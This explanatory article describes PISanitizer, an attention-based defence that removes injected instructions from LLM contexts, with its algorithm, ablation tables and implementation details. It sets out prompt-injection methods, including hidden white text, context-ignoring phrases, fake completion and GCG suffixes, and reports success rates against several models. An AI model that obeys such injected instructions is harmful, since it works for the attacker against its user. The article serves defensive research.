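# Removing injected instructions from an LLM's context by reading its attention weights

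## Background: injected instructions and attention weights

Attention-based sanitization defends applications built on large language models (LLMs) against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads as data, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. The defence uses attention weights, which are numbers the model computes anyway, to find and delete the words of the injected instructions.

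Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives all its input as one string of text. That string contains both the user's request and the web page, email or report it concerns, with no firm boundary between instructions and data.

### A question, a document and a hidden order

Suppose a reader gives an LLM a research paper and asks which dataset its authors used. The paper is 8,000 tokens long, where tokens are the words and word pieces that a model splits text into. Somebody with access to the file has added a sentence on page six, in white text on a white background, that instructs the model to name a different dataset and output nothing else. The reader can't see this sentence, but the software that converts the PDF to text extracts it with the rest, and the model may well give the wrong name.

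The reader's question is the target instruction, and the paper, including any inserted text, is the context. The white sentence is the injected instruction, and the model that answers the reader is the backend model. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition of prompt injection in these terms. Without an attack, a backend model f receives the target instruction s joined to the context x and returns f(s ⊕ x). The attacker replaces x with an altered context x̃, chosen so that f(s ⊕ x̃) accomplishes the attacker's task instead. Its example is a job applicant whose résumé contains invisible text that makes a screening tool answer "yes" to a question about experience.

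Hidden text of this kind works on recent assistants. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with a problem that existed only in the PDF's extractable text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the invisible problem anyway. Criminals also use hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with concealed instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino's earlier article, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), reports that another firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

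All of these are indirect injections, in which the instruction comes in through outside data. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described them in an early paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In a direct injection, such as most jailbreaks, the instruction is in the user's own prompt. Planting a false statement in a document without an instruction is a different attack, and it is harder to catch by looking for instructions.

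Researchers differ on how much the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues assumed an outsider who can alter the data but cannot see the application's prompt or which model it runs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the attention-based defence PISanitizer in the paper of that name, assumed a much stronger attacker who has the backend model's parameters, knows the target instruction and the whole context, and can insert text anywhere in the context. A defence that withstands this stronger attacker is more useful. Liu and colleagues ruled out changes to the target instruction and tampering with the backend model, and the tests of sanitization also exclude these.

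### Counting successes and losses

Every test measures the attack success rate (ASR) and utility. ASR is the fraction of attacked inputs on which the backend model carries out the injected instruction. Utility is how well the model does the user's task, according to the task's benchmark metric.

Utility is therefore measured on different scales for different tasks. For question answering, it is usually an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. For summaries, it is ROUGE-L, which is based on long word sequences shared with a reference summary. For code, it is character-by-character similarity to the correct line. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scores only 0.32 without an attack on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, so if it scores 0.31 with a defense, it has lost almost no utility.

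Neither number means much alone. For example, a program that deleted every document would reduce the ASR to zero but be useless. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued that a defence must both preserve the model's general abilities and withstand attacks adapted to it, across varied target and injected instructions. The existing defences they tested this way did worse than their developers had reported.

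An ASR also depends on the test, so it can mislead when quoted without it. In the PISanitizer experiments, GPT-5 with no defence obeyed 1% of injections on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. The injected instruction told the model to output a particular wrong answer. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, used injected tasks written to fit each document: phishing links, advertisements, false notices that a subscription had expired, and imitation server errors. With short passages as context and the task inserted without any further trick, GPT-5 obeyed 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

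The two papers also score attacks differently. When the injected instruction demanded a fixed answer, PISanitizer counted the attack as successful if the output began with that answer. For open-ended instructions, it used GPT-4o as the judge. PIArena used a model as the judge throughout, and its manual check of 100 verdicts found 98 correct.

### The fixed attacks

A fixed attack is written without regard to the defence it will face. Six fixed attacks recur in tests of sanitization. All contain an injected instruction, but they differ in what the attacker puts around it to make the model comply. The table gives their attack success rate (ASR) against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Geng and colleagues measured for PISanitizer.

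| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | ASR, Qasper | ASR, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Insert the instruction with nothing around it | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Escape character | Suggest a break in the text with a special character, such as a new line | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Context ignoring | Tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Fake completion | Supply a made-up answer, so that the user's task looks finished | 0.89 | 0.57 |
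| Combined | Use the three preceding devices together | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| GCG | Add a suffix, found with the model's gradients, that makes obedience more likely | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Liu and colleagues devised the combined attack and found it the strongest of the five hand-written attacks on average, over 49 pairings of target and injected tasks. In the HotpotQA column, however, the context-ignoring attack did better. Even the naive attack succeeds more than half the time.

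GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) works differently. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) as a way to make models answer harmful requests, and others then turned it to prompt injection. The attacker starts with some suffix S after the injected instruction and measures the loss

L = −log P(Y | target instruction ⊕ context ⊕ injected instruction ⊕ S),

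where Y is the output the attacker wants. The loss is small when the model is likely to produce Y. Gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the input, point to tokens worth swapping; the attacker swaps, measures again and repeats. The PISanitizer tests allowed up to 500 rounds. The finished suffix reads as gibberish. Finding it takes access to the model's parameters, so an attacker cannot run the method directly on a closed model such as GPT-5.

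### Ignoring, alarming, deleting

One kind of defence trains the backend model to ignore injected instructions. Meta-SecAlign, a leading example, fine-tunes a model on preferences between responses so that it favours those that stick to the user's task. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise the application's messages over the user's, and the user's over third-party content. The model still followed 76% of the plain injections in PIArena. This kind of defence also requires the ability to modify the model, which most customers of closed models don't have.

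Other defences detect injected instructions and raise an alarm. In known-answer detection, for example, the defender gives a model the suspect context along with an instruction to repeat a secret string of random characters. If the model does not repeat the string, something in the context has probably diverted it. DataSentinel, a detector that appears in many of the comparisons, fine-tunes the detecting model to make this check more reliable.

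Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that detection alone does not recover the clean data, so the application stops and the user's task goes undone. In the research paper example, the reader gets no dataset name. An attacker who only wants to make a document unusable therefore succeeds by triggering the detector.

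Sanitization deletes suspected injected tokens from the context before the backend model processes it. The model then performs the task on the remaining text and needs no changes. The hard part is deciding what to delete. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) looks for whole sentences that are incompatible with the user's instruction, traces the incompatibility into neighbouring sentences, and removes the span. PISanitizer uses attention weights to select individual tokens. Rennervate, built by Zhong and colleagues, does too, but it relies on a detector trained on labelled attacks.

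Long contexts make it harder to run a detector first and delete text only when it flags an injection. If the white sentence in the research paper is 25 tokens long, it makes up about 0.3% of the 8,000-token text, so it barely changes a measure taken over the whole document. Splitting the document into windows and testing each one makes the sentence a larger share of the text being tested, but every extra window adds another chance of error. With 50 windows and a 1% false alarm rate per window, a clean document would trigger at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, if the errors were independent.

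In the PISanitizer paper, Geng and colleagues tested three prompt injection detectors on six long-context datasets from a benchmark whose prompts run from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every document, clean or not. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged no clean documents but missed between 50% and 99% of the attacked ones. These error rates make all three about equally useless for deciding when to delete text.

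The PIArena results for DataSentinel support the point about length. Utility stayed at 0.99 out of 1.0 on clean short passages but fell from 0.54 to 0.13 on the long version of HotpotQA, because DataSentinel rejected so many harmless inputs. Length does not explain every loss, though, since Attention Tracker cut utility to 0.61 on the same short passages.

### Where attention weights come from

Almost all current LLMs are versions of the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

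The attention step runs several times in parallel, in units known as heads. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones with matrices learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the first draws on the second. The value is what it draws. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

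Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key.

For a token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with each token j's key and divides it by √d to get a score. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get the attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The head divides by √d because dot products tend to grow with the number of dimensions in the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a range where training makes little progress.

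In models that write text from left to right, a token must not draw on later tokens, so the head sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. For each token, a head's weights therefore lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over that token and all those before it.

The total attention is therefore fixed at 1. If it were spread evenly over 8,000 tokens, each would have a weight of 0.000125, so a token with a weight of 0.01 has 80 times the even share. Some attention always goes to text outside the context, such as the user's instruction, so the weights on the context alone add up to less than 1.

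The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so every context token receives 1,024 separate weights from a single output token. For the research paper, that is about eight million weights per output token. Different heads do different jobs, and many of their weights have nothing to do with instructions. A defence has to combine the 1,024 weights into one score per token before it can decide which tokens to remove. It also has to assume that a token with a high weight influenced the output, which is open to dispute.

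Geng and colleagues built PISanitizer on the expectation that when a model follows an instruction in a text, its attention concentrates on that instruction's tokens. An injected instruction that is more effective at making a model obey should therefore stand out more. They give the context to a sanitizing model, with a sanitization instruction to do whatever the text says, and read the attention weights between the context and the first output token. PISanitizer then deletes the text with unusually high weights and passes the rest to the backend model.

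## Setting up the model whose attention is read

### Where the step sits and which model does it

PISanitizer runs after an application fetches a document and before the backend model reads it. In the research paper example, it has to run after software converts the PDF to text, because the white sentence doesn't appear among the others until then. An agent (a model that acts through tools) collects new text as it works, so in one agent test Geng and colleagues sanitized the result of each tool call.

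The sanitizing model never receives the reader's question, so a defender can clean a document once and reuse it for any number of questions. The defender might be a company that builds this step into its product, or a person who cleans a downloaded web page before passing it to a chatbot.

Geng and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the sanitizing model and tested it with different backend models, including four closed models from OpenAI. The small model protected the larger ones well. When GPT-4.1 wrote the next line of a program, for example, the combined attack succeeded on 73% of inputs without a defence and on none after the Llama model cleaned them.

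This arrangement depends on the sanitizing model reacting to an injected instruction much as the backend would. Both models seem to react similarly to instructions in plain English, but they might not if only the stronger model can understand the instruction. If an attacker wrote it in a cipher that GPT-5 can decode and an 8-billion-parameter model can't, the small model would be unlikely to attend to it. Geng and colleagues did not compare sanitizing models, so their results don't show how much the choice matters. A model like Meta-SecAlign, which is trained to ignore injected instructions, would probably do badly, because the sanitizing model needs to be susceptible to them. This susceptibility is safe here because the sanitizing model has no tools and the defender throws its output away.

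*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also uses an open model in place of a closed one, but to find the passages responsible for a malicious output after an attack has succeeded. If GPT-5 produced the output, an investigator feeds that output and the context to an open model and reads its attention weights. PISanitizer has no malicious output to start from, so it has to provoke one.

### Getting at the weights

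The sanitizing model has to be open because the defender needs to read its attention weights. Companies that sell access to closed models return the generated text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. With an open model, the defender runs the network and can record any value it computes.

Copying all the weights would take a lot of memory. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so an 8,000-token context gives a table with 64 million entries per head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. At two bytes per weight, the tables would take about 131 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes of memory on the GPU that Geng and colleagues used for their timings. Almost all of those weights measure how much the context's tokens attend to one another, but PISanitizer needs only the weights for a single output token. These make up one row of each table, or about eight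 million numbers in total, which take 16 megabytes.

The second obstacle is that fast attention software doesn't return the weights. FlashAttention, a common choice for long inputs, loads keys and values in blocks small enough for the GPU's fastest memory, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the scores. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* (2023) contrasts approximate methods, which may reduce a model's quality, with FlashAttention, which computes exact attention and gains its speed by taking account of reads and writes between levels of GPU memory. But the exact result is the weighted sum of the values, and FlashAttention doesn't keep the weights used to compute it.

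The simplest remedy is to switch to a slower implementation that keeps the attention weights. PIArena loads open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, according to *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the platform's code. In Transformers, a developer can select the plain "eager" version of attention and request the weights as an output. Eager attention builds the full tables, which take at least 4 gigabytes per layer for an 8,000-token context. Code can keep the total manageable by saving the one useful row from each layer and discarding the rest before the next layer runs.

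A developer can also let FlashAttention process the context and then compute the missing row separately. The model stores the context's keys anyway, because it needs them to generate text. If q is the query at the output position and K holds the stored keys, each head's weights are

softmax(qKᵀ / √d),

which is the earlier attention formula with one query in place of many. Since FlashAttention is exact, these weights match the ones the model used, apart from rounding. An answer on Hugging Face's forum, *Extract Attention Weights from a Specific Layer and Head Efficiently*, describes a narrower version of the same economy, in which a modified attention module computes and stores weights only for the layer and head that the developer wants.

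Geng and colleagues don't describe how PISanitizer extracts attention weights. AttnTrace also needs these weights, but Wang and colleagues ran their open models with FlashAttention-2 to save memory, so they presumably computed the weights separately. Extraction need not be slow, since PISanitizer took about 1.8 seconds on average to sanitize a long context.

### Telling the model to obey

Geng and colleagues first considered a more obvious design, in which a model answers the user's question and the defender deletes whatever the answer depended on. But good answers depend on the context too. A model asked which dataset the researchers used will attend to the sentence that names it, perhaps as strongly as to the injected white sentence. If the defender deletes both, the paper no longer contains the answer.

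The sanitization instruction omits the question. The default version begins "Do anything you are told to do in the following context." The context comes next, followed by reminders to do only what the user asks and to leave out any explanation, and finally a cue for the response. The sentence naming the dataset is now no more useful than the sentences around it, because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. The white sentence does, so a model trying to obey the paper should attend to it. The prompt separates instructions from other text, but it can't distinguish hostile instructions from harmless ones, such as the payment instructions on a genuine invoice.

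Geng and colleagues tested the idea by varying the prompt on 100 HotpotQA questions under the naive attack. Of the six fixed attacks, the naive one got past PISanitizer most often on this dataset, so it leaves the most room to see a difference between prompts.

| What the sanitizing model receives with the context | Utility, no attack | Utility, naive attack | ASR, naive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
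| (No defence) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| No sanitization instruction | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| The target instruction | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Sanitization instruction 1 (default) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Sanitization instruction 2 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Sanitization instruction 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Sanitization instruction 4 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The defense provides most of its protection even without a sanitization instruction, lowering the ASR from 0.63 to 0.10. This suggests that an instruction-tuned model attends to instructions even when not asked to. Adding a sanitization instruction lowers the ASR further, to 0.03 or 0.04. The difference is six or seven questions out of 100, so its exact size is uncertain, but utility also improves, with and without an attack.

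The target instruction, the design that Geng and colleagues rejected, stopped more attacks than any other prompt. It also reduced utility on clean contexts from 0.59 to 0.42. HotpotQA is a hard case for this design because each answer draws on several documents, and losing one fact can make the answer wrong.

A small nonzero ASR on clean contexts also supports this reading. It was 0.02 both with the target instruction and with no instruction, although there was no attack to succeed. Geng and colleagues saw the same thing with a different defence, DataFilter, and attributed it to the dataset's yes-or-no questions. If a model loses the text it needs and answers such a question wrongly, its answer can match the one the attacker would have wanted.

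The four sanitization instructions are worded differently but give similar results. The second drops the reminders that follow the context in the default version. The third describes the text as long and noisy, with a clear instruction somewhere inside, and the fourth tells the model to find the user's task in the noise and follow it strictly. The last two are false for a clean document that contains no instruction, and could lead the model to pick out an innocent sentence. Utility without an attack still stayed at 0.59. A defender probably doesn't need to spend long on the wording, at least for injections as direct as these.

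### Stopping after one token

The sanitizing model generates only one token. Geng and colleagues argue that the attention weights for the first output token already capture most of the injected instruction's influence, so generating more tokens would add computation but little information. Each token requires a pass through the network, so a 300-token response would take about 300 passes.

The argument is easy to accept for their default injected instruction, which tells the model to output a particular wrong answer and nothing else. The first token is then part of the attacker's answer, so the model has to draw on the injected instruction to produce it.

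Other injections take effect later in the response. An attacker may want a normal summary with a phishing link in the last line. If the attention weights were read at the backend model's own first token, they might show no sign of the injected instruction, because the summary would begin the same way with or without it. The sanitization instruction makes this less likely by removing the user's request for a summary, so the model has nothing to do except follow the attacker. Some injections could still be missed. "Summarize this document and end with the following link" calls for a summary first, and the response might open with a word like "The", which could begin almost any response.

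Geng and colleagues report no experiment that varies the number of output tokens. Their default test also can't reveal late effects, because it counts an attack as successful only if the backend's output begins with the attacker's answer.

Another of their tests, which used 100 everyday instructions, gives better evidence. One example is to name the river that runs through London, in addition to doing the main task. GPT-4o judged whether any part of the response followed the injected instruction. On GovReport, where the task is to summarize government reports, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 35% of these instructions under the combined attack. Its average utility was 0.34, the same as without an attack. On MultiNews, where the task is to summarize news articles, it followed 60%, and utility fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. In many cases, then, the model must have written a decent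 summary and followed the injected instruction in the same response. PISanitizer reduced the ASR to zero on all six datasets.

So one token seems to be enough for an injected instruction that adds to the user's task without replacing it. The result is less informative about instructions that take effect only at the end of a long answer, because Geng and colleagues don't report where in the responses the extra material appeared. The combined attack is also blatant, since it includes a statement that the task is complete and a command to ignore previous instructions.

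A sanitizing model may also not attend to conditional instructions. In the AttnTrace experiments, Wang and colleagues injected instructions to give a wrong answer when the user asked a particular question. A sanitizing model isn't given the user's question, so the condition isn't met, but the model may attend to the instruction anyway. When Geng and colleagues tried a conditional instruction as an adaptive attack, PISanitizer still stopped it.

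Some methods use more of the output. For a context token i, AttnTrace computes the average

(1 / (L · H · |Y|)) Σⱼ Σₕ Σₗ a(l, h, i, j),

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, |Y| the number of tokens in the output Y, and a(l, h, i, j) the weight that output token j gives to token i in head h of layer l. This is affordable because the output already exists and the model can process all of it in one pass. Zhong and colleagues also pool attention over response tokens in Rennervate.

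### Which position the weights belong to

"The attention weights of the first output token" can mean either the weights used to predict that token or the weights computed when it is fed back into the model. If the sanitizing model's prompt, including the context, has n tokens, the model predicts the first output token from the vector at position n, so the weights used to predict it are those at position n. If generation continues, the token goes in at position n + 1, where it gets its own query and attention weights, and the model uses the resulting vector to predict the second output token.

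Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the last input token's representation determines the next token, but their formulas use the attention weights of the output tokens. To get these weights, they append the output to the prompt, run the model on the combined text and read the weights at the output positions. Their mathematical analysis also uses the query of the first output token.

Geng and colleagues describe PISanitizer similarly. Its algorithm first generates o and then passes o to the function that extracts the weights, and they refer to attention "from the generated output token". Taken literally, this puts the query at position n + 1. But people also use such phrases loosely for the step that produces a token, and the PISanitizer paper gives no formula for the query that would show which meaning is intended.

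When a developer generates a single token with Transformers and requests the attention weights, the library returns those from the pass over the prompt, which ends at position n. Getting the weights at n + 1 requires feeding o back in for another pass. This takes little compute because the model has already stored the keys and values for the rest of the text.

The choice of position could also affect what the defender deletes. The prompt always ends with the same words, so the token at position n is the same for every document, and its query varies only with the text before it. The query at n + 1 also depends on o. If o is the first piece of the attacker's answer, heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token may attend to that answer inside the injected instruction. If o is a common word such as "The", the same heads may attend to harmless text. Both positions should give high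 weights to an instruction that the model is following, but a deletion threshold that suits one may not suit the other, so anyone who rebuilds the defence from the paper should test both.

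## From attention weights to deleted text

Once the sanitizing model has generated its first output token, the defender has 1,024 attention weights for every token in the context. PISanitizer reduces these weights to one score per token, finds runs of neighbouring tokens with high scores, and deletes the strongest run if its highest score passes a threshold. It then repeats the procedure on the shortened text, for at most five rounds in total.

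### One score per token

Let a(l, h, k) be the weight that head h in layer l gives to context token k. Geng and colleagues first average over the H heads in each layer:

s(l, k) = (1/H) Σₕ a(l, h, k).

The token's score is the largest of these averages:

sₖ = maxₗ s(l, k).

Averaging across a layer's heads limits the effect of a single unusual head. If only one of 32 heads attends to a token, its attention weight on that token must be 0.32 to produce a score of 0.01, PISanitizer's threshold for deletion.

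A token's score is its maximum over the layers. Geng and colleagues argue that averaging would dilute the signal, because some layers respond strongly to an injected instruction and others are much less informative. Suppose a token averages 0.03 in one of the 32 layers and 0.001 in each of the others. Its average over all layers is about 0.002, but its score is 0.03.

Taking the maximum across layers also makes it easier for a harmless token to get a high score, since heavy attention in any one layer is enough. In a sanitizing model with 80 layers, every token would have more chances to score high, so a threshold that suits Llama-3.1-8B might be too low.

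### Finding and deleting a group

The simplest rule, deleting every token whose score is above the threshold, tends to leave parts of an instruction behind because a model doesn't attend evenly to all its words. Long instructions make the problem worse. Since each head's weights sum to 1, fewer than 100 tokens can average above 0.01 across a layer's heads. If an injected instruction is 300 tokens long, most of its tokens won't exceed 0.01 in any given layer, however closely the model follows the instruction.

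PISanitizer instead evaluates neighbouring tokens together. Geng and colleagues reason that an injected instruction is usually an unbroken sequence, so a token next to an injected one is more likely to be injected too.

The first step is to smooth the scores, which raises weak tokens inside a strong passage and shrinks isolated spikes. PISanitizer uses a Savitzky–Golay filter, a method from 1964 for cleaning up laboratory measurements. For each token, the filter fits a low-degree polynomial to the scores in a window centred on that token, and replaces the score with the polynomial's value at the centre. The window is nine tokens wide for contexts of more than 500 tokens and five tokens wide for shorter ones. With a window of five and a quadratic polynomial, the smoothed score is

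s̄ₖ = (−3sₖ₋₂ + 12sₖ₋₁ + 17sₖ + 12sₖ₊₁ − 3sₖ₊₂) / 35.

A moving average would weight all five scores equally, which flattens and widens peaks. The SciPy Cookbook's *Savitzky Golay Filtering* (2007) recommends the Savitzky-Golay filter because it preserves the shape of a signal better, and Geng and colleagues chose it for the same reason.

The second step is to find peaks, which are tokens with a higher smoothed score than their neighbours. PISanitizer ignores peaks below 0.005 because otherwise it would count every small fluctuation in thousands of tokens of ordinary text.

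Third, PISanitizer merges peaks that are less than 10 tokens apart into one group, because the attention to a single instruction often has several peaks. Each group Gᵢ consists of the consecutive tokens surrounding its peaks.

The last step decides whether to delete anything. Each group's strength is the highest original score among its tokens, before smoothing:

vᵢ = max sₖ over the tokens k in Gᵢ.

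(The paper prints "argmax" here, but the accompanying text describes the maximum.) PISanitizer takes the group with the largest vᵢ and deletes all its tokens if vᵢ is greater than θ = 0.01. Otherwise, it leaves the context unchanged. One token above the threshold is therefore enough for PISanitizer to delete the whole group, even if the instruction is long.

After a deletion, PISanitizer runs the sanitizing model again on the remaining text, in case the attacker put instructions in several places. It stops when a pass deletes nothing or after the fifth pass. Rerunning the model probably also helps when a page contains two competing instructions. The model may follow one and largely ignore the other, which could then get a low score until the first is deleted.

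### Details that a rebuild has to settle

Geng and colleagues smooth the scores and find the peaks with two functions from SciPy, a scientific Python library. Their paper leaves out two details that affect the result.

A developer has to choose the degree of the polynomial, because SciPy's smoothing function has no default for it. Quadratic and cubic fits give identical results except near the ends of the text. A straight-line fit turns the filter into a moving average. A fourth-degree polynomial can pass exactly through any five points, so with a window of five it wouldn't smooth the scores at all.

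The paper also doesn't specify how far a group extends from its peaks, only that it contains the tokens "surrounding" them. A developer could include every token whose smoothed score is above a fixed level or above half the peak's height, or every token within a set number of positions of a peak.

The beginning and end of the context also need care, because attackers often add their text at the end. The first and last few tokens don't have a full window around them. SciPy offers several ways to fill the gap, such as repeating the nearest score, mirroring the sequence, or borrowing scores from the opposite end. Borrowing makes little sense here, since the first words of a document are unrelated to its last. SciPy's peak finder also never counts the first or last position as a peak, so it misses a peak at the final token when the smoothed scores climb steadily to it. A developer can avoid this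 by adding a zero to each end of the smoothed scores before the search.

### An example with 20 tokens

In this example, a context has 20 tokens, and tokens 11 to 17 are an injected instruction. Token 4 is harmless but looks a little like a command, such as "see" in "see Table 2". It scores 0.012, and every other harmless token scores 0.001. The table shows the scores of token 4 and the injected tokens before and after smoothing with a window of five and a quadratic fit. For the last column, a group extends outwards from its peaks while the smoothed score stays above 0.005, which is one possible choice.

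| Token | Score | Smoothed score | Plain cut-off at 0.01 | First pass of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (harmless) | 0.012 | 0.0063 | Deleted | Kept |
| 11 | 0.006 | 0.0090 | Kept | Deleted |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.0132 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 13 | 0.012 | 0.0209 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 14 | 0.030 | 0.0211 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.0255 | Deleted | Deleted |
| 16 | 0.024 | 0.0179 | Deleted | Deleted |
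| 17 | 0.008 | 0.0108 | Kept | Deleted |

The original scores in the instruction peak at tokens 12, 14 and 16. Smoothing turns these into a single peak at token 15. Token 4 remains a peak, at 0.0063, just above the 0.005 minimum. The minimum removes a ripple of about 0.001 at tokens 7 and 8.

The two remaining peaks are 11 tokens apart, so they stay in separate groups. The instruction's group has a strength of 0.030, and token 4's group has a strength of 0.012. PISanitizer deletes only the stronger group, tokens 11 to 17.

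The plain cut-off does worse because it wrongly deletes token 4 and leaves the first and last tokens of the instruction. Raising the cut-off to 0.02 keeps token 4 but deletes only tokens 14 and 16, leaving five of the seven injected tokens.

The result depends on the unstated details. If groups extended only to half the height of the peak, the first pass would delete tokens 12 to 16 and leave the same two fragments as the plain cut-off. Skipping the smoothing would be worse, because the peaks at tokens 4 and 12 are only eight apart. All four peaks would merge into one group, and the harmless words between token 4 and the instruction would also be deleted. Even with smoothing, if "see" were token 6 instead of token 4, its peak would be nine tokens from the one at 15, and the two would merge.

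PISanitizer keeps token 4 in the first pass only because another group is stronger. In the second pass, token 4 belongs to the strongest remaining group. If the scores don't change, its smoothed score is still above 0.005 and its original score above θ, so PISanitizer deletes it.

The scores would change somewhat because the model processes the text again. The deleted tokens' scores added up to 0.118, and that attention has to go elsewhere. If all the scores came from one layer and the attention spread over the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing scores, token 4 would rise from 0.012 to nearly 0.014. But much of the attention could go to the sanitization instruction instead, so its score might also fall.

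If the polynomial is quadratic, isolated words are less likely to be deleted in long contexts. With a window of nine, smoothing reduces a lone spike to about a quarter of its height. A single word surrounded by near-zero scores then needs a score of about 0.019 to reach the 0.005 minimum, so no pass would delete "see", which scores 0.012. With a window of five, a score of about 0.01 is enough to reach the minimum.

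### Testing the steps on HotpotQA

Geng and colleagues replaced parts of the procedure with simpler ones and measured the effect on 100 HotpotQA questions, with and without the combined attack.

| Method | Utility, no attack | Utility, combined attack | ASR, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Plain cut-off at 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Plain cut-off at 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
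| Plain cut-off at 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Grouping, with scores averaged over all heads and layers | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Grouping, with the maximum over layers | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

No plain cut-off does well on every measure. A cut-off of 0.01 stops nearly all the attacks but lowers utility on clean documents by 0.05, presumably because it deletes some words needed for the answer. A cut-off of 0.05 does not lower utility on clean documents, but one attack in six succeeds. It still prevents most of the attacks that work without a defence. Few tokens can score that high, so deleting a handful of words must often be enough to disable an instruction as short as "You should only output" followed by an answer.

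Grouping uses the same 0.01 threshold as the lowest cut-off but avoids its loss on clean documents. This is probably partly because smoothing and the 0.005 minimum remove isolated spikes before the threshold applies. The experiment can't confirm this because it replaces smoothing, peak finding and merging all at once.

The comparison of averages with maximums is harder to interpret. Averaging over all layers lowered clean utility from 0.59 to 0.55 and left the ASR at 0.01. But a token's average can't exceed its maximum, so with the same settings averaging should delete less text and damage clean documents less. Geng and colleagues don't say whether they changed the threshold for this test. If they lowered it to suit the smaller scores, the drop in utility makes sense, because averaged scores would separate injected tokens from harmless ones less well, and catching the same attacks would mean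 deleting more ordinary text. With 100 questions, a difference of 0.04 could also be partly chance.

They also varied three settings, again under the combined attack. Raising the threshold θ let more attacks through and lowered utility under attack until the results matched those with no defence, as expected, since no group can pass a very high threshold. Utility on clean documents stayed the same at every value of θ they tried, so the danger on this dataset was setting θ too high.

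Changing the merging distance or the smoothing window made little difference. Repeated passes may partly explain this. If the merging distance is too short and an instruction splits into two groups, the first pass deletes one and the second pass can delete the other. The combined attack is also an easy case for these settings because its text is compact and unbroken. The settings would matter more for an instruction spread thinly through a document.

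A defender who changes the sanitizing model should choose θ again. One way is to run the procedure on a few hundred clean documents of the kind the application handles, record the strength of the strongest group in each, and set θ above nearly all of these strengths. The defender can then test that value on injected examples to see how many attacks it misses. The HotpotQA tests are a poor substitute because they used one sanitizing model and documents that rarely contain instructions of their own.

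### The same threshold for 50 tokens and 10,000

The threshold θ doesn't depend on the length of the context, but the typical attention weight falls as the context grows. If attention is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of θ. If it is spread evenly over 50 tokens, each gets 0.02, twice θ.

More generally, if a context of n tokens receives a share c of a layer's attention, an even spread gives each token c/n, which is above 0.01 when n is less than 100c. Every token would therefore exceed 0.01 in a text of fewer than 100 tokens if the context received all the attention, or fewer than 20 tokens if it received a fifth.

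Perfectly even attention would not cause a deletion, because the scores would have no peak. But in a short text, one slightly higher score is enough. Suppose 49 tokens have a score of 0.020 and one in the middle has 0.024. Smoothing gives a peak of about 0.022 at that token, and its original score is more than twice θ, so PISanitizer deletes the group. The amount of text deleted depends on how the group's edges are set. If the group includes every neighbouring token with a smoothed score above 0.005, as in the 20-token example, PISanitizer deletes the whole text.

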